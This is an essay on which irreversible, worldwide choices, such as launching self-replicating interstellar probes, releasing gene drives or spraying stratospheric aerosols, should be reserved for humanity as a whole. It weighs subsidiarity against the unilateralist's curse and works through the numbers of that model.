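# Which irreversible decisions should be reserved for humanity as a whole

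## What it means to reserve a decision for humanity

A reserved decision is one that individuals, companies, communities and single states may not make alone because, in the view of those who would reserve it, it belongs to all of humanity. The idea draws on political philosophy, international law and recent writing about the long-term future. It applies to the small class of actions that would permanently change everyone's situation and that a single person, firm or state could carry out without anyone else's cooperation.

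Suppose a company is ready to launch a spacecraft to another star, where it will mine the asteroids and planets it finds, build copies of itself and send them on to more stars to do the same. The company owns the craft and has paid for the launch. Once the craft leaves, nobody can call it back, because a pursuer would have more machines to catch with every star they reach. Does being able to do this give the company the right to do it?

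Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University, has proposed controls that cap the number of times such machines can replicate. A working cap would keep the spread finite, but better engineering would not settle the matter. The company would still choose the cap, and everyone else would have to trust that it held over thousands of years and many generations of copies.

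Reserving a decision also differs from forbidding the action. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, proposes a clause in future space law that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. This would reserve the decision, since a launch could go ahead if the right people agreed to it. In *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), the philosopher Caleb argues that we should not start any "effectively irreversible" colonisation of space until someone has demonstrated robust constraints that limit the suffering it could cause. A unanimous vote of all nations would not meet that condition. One could hold both views, but a reservation settles only who may decide and leaves open what they should decide.

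"Irreversible" also needs a definition, because almost nothing is irreversible in the strictest sense. Here, a decision is irreversible if nobody could undo it, or if undoing it would be so costly or slow that nobody would in practice do so.

### The presumption in favour of the smallest group

The usual view of who should decide things weighs against reserving decisions for humanity as a whole. Political philosophers call this view subsidiarity. It holds that decisions belong to the smallest or most local group able to handle them, and that a larger body steps in only where the smaller one falls short. Follesdal, in *Subsidiarity*, describes it as a rebuttable presumption for the more local unit, so whoever wants to centralise must show that the more central body would achieve certain objectives more efficiently or effectively.

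Pope Pius XI (1931), in *Quadragesimo Anno*, gave the principle its classic wording. As paraphrased by the Catholic Treasury Network, a theology site, it holds that nobody should take from individuals what they can accomplish by their own initiative and assign it to the community, and that a larger association's proper function is to help smaller ones. Follesdal finds the same pattern much earlier in the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who gave the first duty of care for those who could not look after themselves to the family, then to the community, and only then to the ruler. The European Union's treaty contains a version for fields where the Union and its member states share power. The Union may act only if the states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the "scale or effects" of the action make the Union better placed to do so.

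The presumption is better read as protecting groups that can deal with the consequences of a decision as well as carry it out. Pope Leo XIV restated the principle in a 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence, and the wording quoted in Front Porch Republic's *Subsidiarity* (2026) covers whatever individuals, families and local communities "can" carry out. Read literally, that would leave the launch to the company, since it is able to launch the probe. But a village that manages its own well can also fix the pump, pay for the repair and hear complaints from the people who drink the water. The company can do none of the equivalent things after the launch.

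The reasons for trusting small groups support the same conclusion. Small groups know their own circumstances, their mistakes stay small, their neighbours can watch and copy what works, and people who dislike the result can leave. Follesdal gives an example of leaving from the early Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, where a dissatisfied clan head could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction. The possibility of exit gives local units leverage over the central ruler. None of these safeguards works for a choice that is both irreversible and worldwide in its effects. No region is left without the probes for comparison, nobody can move out of reach, and no later government can repeal the launch. People who propose such exceptions can therefore accept subsidiarity and argue that the smallest group able to handle this choice is humanity as a whole.

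A worldwide effect alone is not enough to reserve a decision for humanity, because many ordinary choices, such as burning fuel, having children and publishing an idea, affect everyone to some degree. If a faint worldwide effect could override subsidiarity's presumption in favor of local decisions, that presumption would have no force. Reserving a decision should therefore require a strict test of both how far its effects reach and how permanent they are. Follesdal also points out that subsidiarity gives definite answers only once people have settled the objectives. Someone who values the freedom to settle new worlds and someone who fears suffering on a vast scale could apply the same rule to the same space launch and disagree about who should control it.

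Subsidiarity is the better place to start here because it makes reservation harder to justify, and an argument that overcomes its presumption should also persuade people who never accepted it. The objections to it are still serious. Some philosophers would drop the presumption altogether. On the rival "all-affected" principle, which Follesdal sets beside subsidiarity, the people a decision affects should make it. The decision about the launch would then belong to humanity from the start, and the company would have no presumption in its favor. Critics add that subsidiarity can protect unjust authorities, from the patriarchal family to wicked regimes, even against collective responses to human rights tragedies and climate crises.

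### Three standard cases

The discussion returns to three examples.

A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. The physicist Frank Tipler saw that using local material would remove the supply problem, as Centauri Dreams (2026) recounts. If settled star systems are easier to defend than to attack, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues, whoever launches first could indefinitely keep whatever the probes reach.

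A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and may have interests of its own. A company with enough computers could one day create more digital minds than there are people. If these minds have moral standing, they have a claim to political representation, but Forethought notes that one vote per copy would give most power to the minds that copied themselves fastest.

**Human nature.** Heritable genome editing makes changes to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that pass to descendants, who would in time have children with other people's descendants. Other techniques might reshape minds directly. Forethought imagines a religious believer who makes their own faith very hard to abandon and then modifies their children's beliefs.

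These cases differ enough that one answer may not fit all of them. A probe launch is a single event on a known date. Digital minds could multiply gradually, without anyone ever choosing to create billions of them. Changes to children happen inside the family, the unit Mencius and the popes most wanted to protect, so the presumption against outside interference is strongest there.

### Reasons for reserving, and worries about it

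Supporters give three reasons for reserving a decision for humanity. First, when many agents can each act alone, the action may go ahead because one of them overrates it, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Second, waiting has option value because it preserves the choice of whether to launch probes, whereas a launch can't be undone. Third, the people who will have to live with a decision arguably have a claim to consent to it.

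The argument from error favours pooling the judgments of many people, and it weakens as the lone agent becomes better informed. The argument from waiting concerns when to act more than who decides, so it is as much a reason for a united humanity to hold off as for the company. Only the argument from consent would still count against a company that had weighed everything correctly and chosen the best possible moment. A reader who rejects one of these arguments can still accept the others, but the ban they support would probably be of a different kind.

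The plainest worry about a ban is lost liberty. A ban stops people from doing what they judge to be right with their own property, and enforcing it requires watching them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which contains a plan for policing settlements around other stars, says that this surveillance might have to extend to every large industrial facility in each star system, and accepts that the scheme is incompatible with some conceptions of freedom and privacy.

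Requiring the agreement of all humanity could also lead to paralysis. A good choice might never get that agreement, and the loss could be very great. Defenders of space settlement fear that sceptical arguments will delay or prevent a flourishing future in space in this way. A permanent failure to act is also not obviously more reversible than an action, at least for the people who would otherwise have lived.

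The worry about power may be the hardest to answer. A body that could stop every company and state from doing something would also have the power to do much else. Forethought warns that a world government with no rival states, and with advanced AI to keep it in place, could preserve its constitution for an extremely long time. That would be lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can change any longer. Creating an authority to guard against irreversible choices could therefore be irreversible itself, and that decision ought to face the same tests.

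### Why the question has become pressing

A number of writers now think that these choices, which philosophers could once treat as a thought experiment, could arrive within decades, because they expect AI to speed up technology in general. Forethought makes the fullest version of this argument. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. Forethought thinks it likely that AI will match human research effort within two decades, after which total effort would grow at close to the AI rate.

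Later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones, and researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work. In one analysis that models both effects, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years takes a 600-fold rise in research effort over the decade, or roughly one doubling a year. Allowing for experiments and equipment that extra thinking cannot speed up raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. The analysis's conservative scenario yields a rise of about ten million-fold, a thousand times the higher requirement.

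That apparently wide margin depends on an assumed allowance for physical bottlenecks, and the calculation starts only once AI has matched human researchers. The three cases should have separate forecasts, because the paper predicts faster progress in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation than in those that depend on slow or expensive experiments. If that is right, digital minds, which need little beyond computers and software, may well come before star probes or reliable changes to human inheritance.

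The pace of events matters because collective decisions are slow. Forethought imagines the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A rule requiring worldwide agreement on a space launch would be of little use if people started writing it when the probe was ready to launch. Those who could write such rules hardly discuss them. Forethought suggests this is presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

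Other writers want to delay superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, so its dates are weak evidence about when these events will happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

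Being ready would include knowing who decides. Suppose developers build a superintelligence that defers to humanity, and the company with the probe asks it for help with the launch. The AI would need to know which choices to leave to individuals, such as what to cook or where to live, which to leave to governments, and which to leave to everyone. If nobody has settled this, the most obvious arrangement, as Forethought observes, is that the governing board of the project that built the AI has the final say. A handful of people whom the rest of the world never chose would then decide whether to launch.

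People also cannot simply leave these choices to a wise AI. Some may arrive before any AI deserves that trust, so the work has to start earlier. Someone first has to test whether a choice really is irreversible and really affects everyone. If it fails either test, the presumption in favour of letting the smaller group decide stands. If it passes, they have to estimate how much danger acting alone adds and how much waiting is worth, and apply those estimates case by case to probes, digital minds and human nature. Where the result favours reserving the decision, people must decide who speaks for humanity and by what rule, find a way to enforce the ban, and review it later in case it was a mistake.

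## Testing whether a choice is irreversible and reaches everyone

Four questions help settle whether a choice belongs to humanity as a whole. Can anyone undo the effect, and how much time and resources would that take? Does the effect spread without further human action? Does it take away options from people who had no part in the choice? Could a group smaller than humanity contain the effect?

A choice qualifies to be reserved for humanity as a whole if nobody would in practice undo it within a lifetime, if it removes an option that matters for people everywhere, and if no smaller group could contain its effects. Those effects need not spread, since killing the last breeding pair of a species is permanent even though the effect never spreads. But effects that do spread get harder to undo and contain over time, so an action that looks local in its first week can qualify a few years later.

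### Can anyone undo it?

Any act counts as irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that time runs one way, so a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. A useful test therefore has to name the state of affairs that people lose, such as an Australia without wild rabbits, and ask whether anyone could bring it back.

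Irreversibility comes in degrees. Sunstein notes that people can often restore developed land, at some expense, and even lost forests, but not the dead. Writers are often vague about how long a repair can take before a change counts as irreversible. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which the idea played a real part and found no definition in about three-quarters of them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does define it, but changed its definition between its fifth and sixth assessments. In the fifth, a changed state was irreversible if natural recovery would take much longer than the change had taken. In the sixth, recovery must take much longer than "the time scale of interest". Suppose a lake takes a century to foul and a century to clear.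 The damage is reversible under the older definition but irreversible under the newer one for anyone who wants to fish there in the next twenty years.

Someone has to choose the time scale for judging whether a change is irreversible. Buhr and colleagues point to two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a political horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. *Irreversible social change* treats irreversibility as relational, meaning that a change can only be irreversible for a particular party. For reserved decisions, a human lifetime is a defensible time scale, because people who die before the damage is repaired never benefit from the repair.

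People also misjudge the cost of repair, often because they have a stake in the estimate. Those who want to act tend to call the repair cheap, while those who would have to pay for it tend to call it impossible. Buhr and colleagues warn that calling a loss "irreversible" may only mean that someone has decided the repair costs too much, and that confident talk of repair can serve to excuse harm. A misjudgment usually shows in a repair plan that nobody has tried or agreed to fund. It can also show afterwards, when the people who suffered the loss do not accept the repair. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows that a remedy may not be enough, or that outsiders may never be able to know whether it is.

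The word also has narrower uses. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson 2007) separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense. Sunstein explains that in the economic writing on options, an investment is irreversible if the investor cannot recover the money. A firm never gets its advertising budget back, and an office computer resells for much less than it cost. By that definition, the company with the probe does something irreversible when it pays for the rocket, but it alone bears that loss, so the loss gives nobody else a say in the decision.

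Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that defining lock-in as a state nobody can escape misses central cases, in which the people in power could remake society but never do. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain after. Suppose five countries each have a fair chance of settling most nearby stars, and after one launch a single country has a 90 percent chance. The other outcomes are still possible, but much less likely. Forethought accepts that no bright line separates lock-in from lesser effects, so this definition is better for ranking choices than for dividing them into those that cause lock-in and those that don't.

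Forethought's standard requires that an effect could have failed to occur, that it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that it predictably changes the expected value of the future. This is much stricter than requiring the effect to last a human lifetime, and few actions in history would meet it. A test for reserving decisions can drop the predictability requirement, because an irreversible act whose value nobody can foresee is at least as good a candidate for joint decision. To judge whether the effect could have failed to occur, the test should compare a world where somebody acts with one where nobody does. If any of a hundred landowners might have brought rabbits to Australia, one who refrained might only have delayed their arrival, but a ban would have bound all hundred.

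### Does it spread by itself?

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) retell the case of Australia's rabbits in *The Unilateralist's Curse*. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, reportedly remarking that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A few people with guns and dogs could probably have undone the release in the first week, but Austin had no reason yet to want that.

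A gene drive is an engineered gene that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it, whereas an ordinary gene on one chromosome of a pair passes to half of them on average. If the copying never fails, the drive does its carriers no harm and the animals mate at random, an animal lacks the drive only if it inherits a drive-free chromosome from both parents. The share of chromosomes without the drive is therefore squared in every generation. A drive that starts on 1 percent of chromosomes is on 2 percent after one generation, 28 percent after five and more than 99 percent after nine. A harmless ordinary gene released in the same numbers would still be on about 1 percent.

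For a mosquito that produces a new generation every month, nine generations take nine months. Real populations would take longer, because insects have to travel and some would develop resistance. Even so, a small trial of a gene drive designed to keep spreading may not stay small.

If we wrongly judge that something will stay within its intended area, the mistake becomes visible only when the thing is seen elsewhere, and by then containment has already failed. It is safer to ask beforehand whether the thing makes more of itself and what it needs to do so. Rabbits, for example, needed grass, which Australia had. Fashions and political ideas also spread, but they are not very comparable to rabbits because each person who passes them on could choose not to.

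### Does it close a choice for people who did not make it?

Even a short car trip warms the planet slightly, and its carbon dioxide may stay in the air for centuries. A test based only on lasting worldwide effects would therefore reserve the decision to drive for humanity as a whole. Asking whether a decision also closes off choices avoids this result, because the drive leaves nobody with fewer options.

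The question becomes trivial unless the lost option matters and the people who lose it have no other way to get it back. Sunstein illustrates the first condition with a wisdom tooth. Pulling it is irreversible, but nobody needs a special principle to protect it. He compares this to the rule for preliminary injunctions, under which a judge looks for harm that is both serious and irreparable.

Monetary compensation may not make a loss reversible. Sunstein argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it was unique and that they do not value it on the same scale as money. He also describes existence value, the amount that people would pay to preserve a place or animal they will never see. Counting existence value could make the test reserve every decision for humanity, because somebody far away may care about any forest. A reasonable limit is to count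 such distant concern only when the last example would disappear. Felling one ordinary wood would then not qualify, because other woods remain, but causing an extinction would.

The petrol that humanity burns takes choices away from people, such as those living on low-lying coasts. But no single driver, company or country can cause the whole effect, so climate change calls for shared limits on everyone's combined emissions rather than a decision reserved for humanity as a whole.

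One can catch a wrong answer by asking someone far from the decision how they could still get what they had before. If they could get it only with the permission of the person who acted, the choice is no longer open, even if that person says everyone remains free.

### Could a smaller group contain it?

Subsidiarity leaves a decision to the smallest group that can contain its effects. The sea kept Austin's rabbits in Australia, so the decision would have belonged to the people of Australia, and people in Norway had no claim to a vote. In 1859, however, Australia was a set of separate British colonies with no common government that could have made the decision.

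People often overrate containment because they picture the barrier when it is new. In 1901, Western Australia began building a long fence to keep rabbits out, but rabbits had crossed the line before the fence was finished. A barrier has to be in place before the action, work for as long as the danger lasts, and not depend on the goodwill of people outside it. A plan that needs one institution to guard a boundary for a thousand years will probably fail, because few institutions have lasted that long.

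### Six examples

| Choice | Can anyone undo it within a lifetime? | Does it spread by itself? | Does it close a choice for others? | Could a smaller group contain it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing rabbits in Australia | No. Introduced diseases cut their numbers, but survivors bred back | Yes, by breeding | Yes, for Australians | Yes, because of the sea | Reserve for Australia as a whole |
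| Releasing a gene drive in a wild species | Doubtful. A second drive might overwrite the first, but engineered DNA would remain | Yes, through inheritance | Yes, wherever the species lives | Only if the species lives in one region | Reserve for all countries in its range, or for humanity if the species is worldwide or would die out |
| Editing one embryo | Not for the person born from it | No. On average half of that person's children inherit an edit on one chromosome | Yes, for that person, but not for strangers | Yes. A country can regulate its clinics | Leave to smaller groups |
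| Spraying aerosols into the stratosphere to cool the planet | Yes at first, but harder as hidden warming builds up | No. Particles fall out within a year or two unless aircraft replace them | Yes. Nobody can opt out of the changed climate | No | Borderline for a short programme, reserve a long one |
| Sending one non-replicating interstellar probe | No. Nobody can call it back | No | No | Nothing to contain | Leave to smaller groups |
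| Sending a self-replicating interstellar probe | No | Yes, using local material | Yes, for anyone who might have used or preserved those systems | No | Reserve for humanity |

Neither probe can be recalled, but only the self-copying one qualifies, because the single probe takes nothing from anyone. One version of the interstellar travel clause in Forethought's proposals for space law would allow such travel only if someone has verified that its purpose is scientific and not to acquire resources. Verification would have to cover what the craft can build. Forethought expects that a small spacecraft could carry an advanced AI and tiny general-purpose robots, which would construct an industrial base at the destination, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The owners could therefore launch a single probe and tell it to start copying itself years later.

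Aerosol spraying is the clearest case of a choice whose reversibility grade changes with time. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put sulfur into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree, and the effect faded within a few years. A country that sprayed aerosols for one season could stop, though farmers who lost a harvest to shifted rainfall would not get it back. If the country continued for fifty years while greenhouse gases accumulated, the particles could come to hide a full degree of warming. Stopping suddenly would then bring most of that degree back within a decade or two, so each year of spraying would make stopping more harmful. Bostrom and colleagues use an aerosol programme started by one of twenty capable nations as a hypothetical example, and they add that even actions people can undo may lead to a damaging struggle between those who disagree. Who would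 set the temperature is a separate political dispute.

The grade for a gene drive depends on the animal and the aim. A drive against rats on one remote island might be a matter for the island's government, provided no rat ever leaves by ship. A drive that made an African mosquito unable to carry malaria would concern every country where the mosquito lives. If the aim were to wipe out the species, people elsewhere would also have a claim, by the argument about unique losses, but a weaker one than parents whose children catch malaria.

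Editing one embryo doesn't deserve a harsher grade, even though the edit could pass to descendants indefinitely, because it passes at the ordinary rate. If each carrier has two children, one of them on average inherits the edit, so the number of carriers stays about the same from one generation to the next. Editing millions of embryos would be a different choice and would need its own row.

### When doing nothing is irreversible

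The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston proposed a maxim, which Buhr and colleagues quote, that we should not disturb an ecosystem in a way we could not later repair. This works when leaving things alone keeps them as they are. It gives little guidance when a species will die out unless somebody steps in, or when a cure will come too late for the people who need it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives as one motive for such principles that people often ignored early warnings and suffered avoidable damage. New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* describes how rigid precaution can also cause harm, since a strict rule to protect wildlife would keep the insecticide DDT out of regions where malaria is rife. Sunstein adds that a rule against one irreversible harm can cause another, since cutting fossil fuels may mean building nuclear plants,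 and the money spent on the change cannot be recovered. He concludes that everything depends on how likely and how large the losses are on all sides, and judges that the damage from climate change justifies the irreversible spending.

The test should therefore apply to refusing as well as to acting. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If a gene drive would prevent a third of those deaths and a worldwide ban delays it for five years, about a million people die who would have lived. Nobody can undo those deaths, and they take away every choice from people who had no part in the ban, most of them small children. The ban does as badly on these two questions as the drive could.

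The other two questions distinguish waiting from release somewhat. Deaths from waiting stop accumulating once governments lift the ban and the drive takes hold, and in the meantime any country can hand out bed nets, drugs and vaccines. After a release, the drive continues whatever anyone decides. This is a reason to lean towards waiting when the two losses are of similar size, but it weakens as the death toll from waiting grows.

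It also matters who refuses. If one company declines to release the drive, another still can, so the refusal rules out very little and needs no test. A ban on everyone removes that possibility, so the people who propose it have to put it through the test.

Some choices are lost if a decision takes too long. If only fifty animals of a species remain, the species may die out during ten years of negotiation. Each year that nobody launches a spacecraft, the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies permanently out of reach. When acting and waiting would both be irreversible for everyone, the decision still belongs to everyone, but forbidding action until all agree amounts to choosing to wait. Whoever decides therefore needs a deadline and useful work to do before it.

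In the meantime, a rule from conservation economics called the safe minimum standard can help. It calls for keeping enough of a threatened thing for it to recover, unless the cost is unacceptably high. *Irreversible social change* argues for using the same rule when a social change cannot be reversed, and applies its framework to biofuel producers' land purchases in Tanzania. For the fifty animals, keeping a captive herd would meet the standard during negotiations. No similar safeguard exists for dying patients, so a ban that delays a cure needs a much shorter deadline than one that delays a probe.

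## Estimating the risk when anyone able to act may act

When a choice passes the tests, someone still has to estimate how dangerous it is to let any capable agent make it. The danger exists even if every agent means well. Suppose twenty companies could launch a self-replicating probe, and all of them want what is best for humanity. After studying the question, nineteen decide against a launch, but the twentieth decides in favour and launches. The most favourable of the twenty opinions has determined the outcome, and it is also the one most likely to be too favourable.

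*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a simple model of this problem, the unilateralist's curse. The article is the published version of the 2013 working paper that retells the story of Austin's rabbits.

### How the model works

In the model, an action has a true value, V*, which is its total effect on the common good and is the same whoever acts. If V* is positive, the world is better off when someone acts. Nobody knows V*, so each of N agents forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and as likely to be positive as negative. Each agent acts if their own estimate is above zero.

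Suppose the action is harmful, so V* is below zero. An agent goes wrong by overrating the action by more than the size of the harm. Call the probability of that p. All N agents hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. Then p is about 0.159, and each agent judges correctly 84 percent of the time. The harmful action goes ahead 49.9 percent of the time with four agents, 58 percent with five, 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty.

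The scale is arbitrary, and only the ratio of the harm to the typical error matters. A V* of −1 means the harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it. If the harm is twice as large, P falls to 11 percent for five agents and 37 percent for twenty. Expected damage is therefore greatest from moderately harmful actions, which sensible people can mistake for good ones. This assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large mistakes extremely rare. If judgments about a new technology vary more widely than that, terrible actions are more likely than these figures imply.

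The formula also depends on the number of agents, which is easy to undercount. Four companies that each reconsider a launch every year for five years have twenty chances to make the mistake. If their errors were independent from year to year, the risk would rise from 50 to 97 percent. Real companies tend to repeat their earlier view, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. The companies able to launch also lean towards acting more than a random sample would, which raises p. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, some agents may be unable to act only because they once judged the action bad and never developed the means.

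### Why good intentions do not help

Economists knew a similar problem from auctions, called the winner's curse. Suppose five firms bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them. Each firm's geologists estimate the amount of oil, and the firm with the highest estimate tends to win. The average of the five estimates may be close to the truth, but the highest of five overshoots the truth by about 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the highest of twenty by about 1.87. A winner who doesn't allow for this tends to overpay.

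When V* is −1 and five agents judge the action, the highest estimate averages about +0.16, so someone usually thinks it is worth taking, which explains the result above. The highest estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows. By contrast, Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, implies that a larger group's average judgment gets closer to the truth, provided its members are right more often than not and make independent mistakes.

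An important difference is that the oil firm loses its own money and can bid more carefully next time, whereas a company that overestimates the value of a probe launch harms everyone and gets no second chance.

Goodwill doesn't solve this, because the agents in the model already want the same thing and have no private interest at stake. They also make mistakes in both directions equally often. Selfishness would add a separate problem. Better motives could make things worse, since conscientious people may feel obliged to act on their beliefs.

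The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a possible example. In 1939 he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made an enormous explosion possible. He assumed that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat meant well, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake.

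The opposite problem, a spoiler case, arises when any one agent can block an action. In a Norse myth, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess does not, so he stays in the underworld. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed. If V* is +1 and any of five agents can block the action, at least one of them will do so 58 percent of the time. Giving everyone a veto over a reserved decision would prevent bad launches but also block too many good ones.

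### Three ways to hold back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe three ways of following it. Under this principle, an agent who cares about the common good and could act or block action alone should become less likely to do so, enough that the group could expect to act neither too often nor too rarely.

Agents can deliberate by sharing their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If they pool everything, they can act on their best joint estimate. But agents may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as it would be if scientists accidentally made a form of HIV that spreads through the air. People may also still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

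Agents can each adjust their own estimate without talking to one another. Careful bidders do this in auctions by bidding less than their estimate, because winning suggests the estimate was too high. An agent deciding whether to launch a probe can ask what the launch is probably worth if their estimate is the most optimistic in the group. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the agents' estimates. Two agents then do best if each acts only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents when it exceeds 1.

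With four agents and a V* of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance of the harmful action from 50 to about 9 percent. But it also raises the chance that a beneficial action, with a V* of +1, fails to happen, from less than 0.1 percent to about 6 percent. If only one of the four agents adopts the threshold, the chance of the harmful action falls only to 42 percent. A single company's restraint therefore adds little safety, which favours a rule that binds every capable agent over an appeal to each one's conscience.

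Agents can also defer to others in what they do while keeping their own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". A deliberately silly version lets only the tallest agent decide. More sensible versions tell agents to follow existing laws and customs, to accept the result of a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, to act only if they think a majority would approve. Following national law will not be enough for choices that affect the whole world, because the country that rates the action most highly is the most likely to permit it, so the curse recurs among countries.

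The table compares these rules for five agents with the same errors as before.

| Rule | Harmful action (V* = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial action (V* = +1) does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent acts on their own estimate | 58% | 0.01% |
| One agent, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 16% |
| Each agent acts only above a threshold of about 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All agents average their estimates | 1% | 1% |

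Choosing one agent in advance to decide removes nearly three-quarters of the risk of a harmful action, because it leaves only one chance to make the mistake, even though it improves no one's judgment. But it brings a 16 percent chance of missing a good action. Voting and averaging prevent more harmful actions and miss few good ones, but they require the agents to find one another and keep their word.

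### What rational agents would do

The agents in the basic model take their own estimates at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the mathematics but argues that rational agents would not do this, because they would consider what their own decision implies about the other agents' decisions.

Suppose fifteen scientists have each made the same discovery and must decide separately whether to publish it. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly withholding. Each scientist sees a private light, green for good or red for bad, which is right 75 percent of the time.

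If everyone who sees a green light publishes, a scientist who sees green should keep quiet. The scientist's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, which would mean the other fourteen all saw red. One green light against fourteen red ones makes publication almost certainly bad. But if everyone who sees green keeps quiet for this reason, the scientist can learn nothing about the others' lights from their silence, and has good reason to trust the green light and publish.

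The solution is for each scientist who sees green to publish with a probability of about 15 percent. Silence from the other fourteen is then weak evidence that publication is bad. It shifts the odds three to one against publishing, exactly cancelling the three-to-one shift in favour from a green light. No scientist can do better by changing only their own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved more generally that if identical agents share the same goals and cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all follow is a Nash equilibrium.

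The group is still wrong in about 30 percent of cases. If publication is bad, someone publishes about 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent when everyone naively follows their light. If publication is good, there is about an 18 percent chance that nobody publishes. One scientist chosen by lot who followed their own light would be wrong in 25 percent of cases, and a majority vote of all fifteen in less than 2 percent. Adding more scientists would not help much, since the two error rates settle near 42 and 19 percent as the group grows. With other assumptions about the lights and the stakes, the errors can be much smaller or much larger.

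The game theorists' reply therefore corrects the common misunderstanding that, in a large enough group of careful, well-meaning people, someone is bound to act. But it does little to show that leaving a choice to them is safe. The strategy also requires each agent to know roughly how many others there are and then choose at random whether to act. A company's board seems unlikely to decide that way whether to launch a probe.

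Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people reason in this way. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports experiments in which groups decided cases like juries. When a conviction needs every vote, a juror's vote only matters if everyone else votes to convict, so a juror with weak evidence of innocence should suspect that it is misleading and vote to convict. The game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer had predicted that this reasoning would make unanimous juries convict more innocent people than majority juries do. Individuals did tend to vote strategically, but the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings with a model in which people reason strategically but make mistakes.

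Auction experiments show a plainer failure, in which people forget to ask what winning would tell them about an item's value. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with bids that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman collected in 1994. When winning was bad news about the item's value, people bid 3.78 on average, although fully rational bidders would have bid about 3. When the same kind of oversight led people to bid too low, they bid 0.74 instead of about 1. When the oversight didn't matter, they bid 2.03 and the right answer was about 2, so they could do the sums. In a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, firms bidding in American federal auctions did much better, but they had experience and lost money when they were wrong. An agent deciding whether to launch the first self-replicating probe has had no practice, which puts it closer to the people in the laboratory.

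### How often institutions already prevent the problem

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, agrees with the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Most cities could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, he says, but it seems very unlikely that one would do so while the rest of the world objected. Countries negotiate slowly over such projects and share information and estimates along the way, so institutions built to solve other problems can also prevent the curse.

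Armstrong adds that society often benefits when optimists go ahead. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch the dangers. A founder whose idea most people think is worthless will probably fail, but a market economy needs such founders to try. In both cases the first step commits nobody else, and someone can stop the project later.

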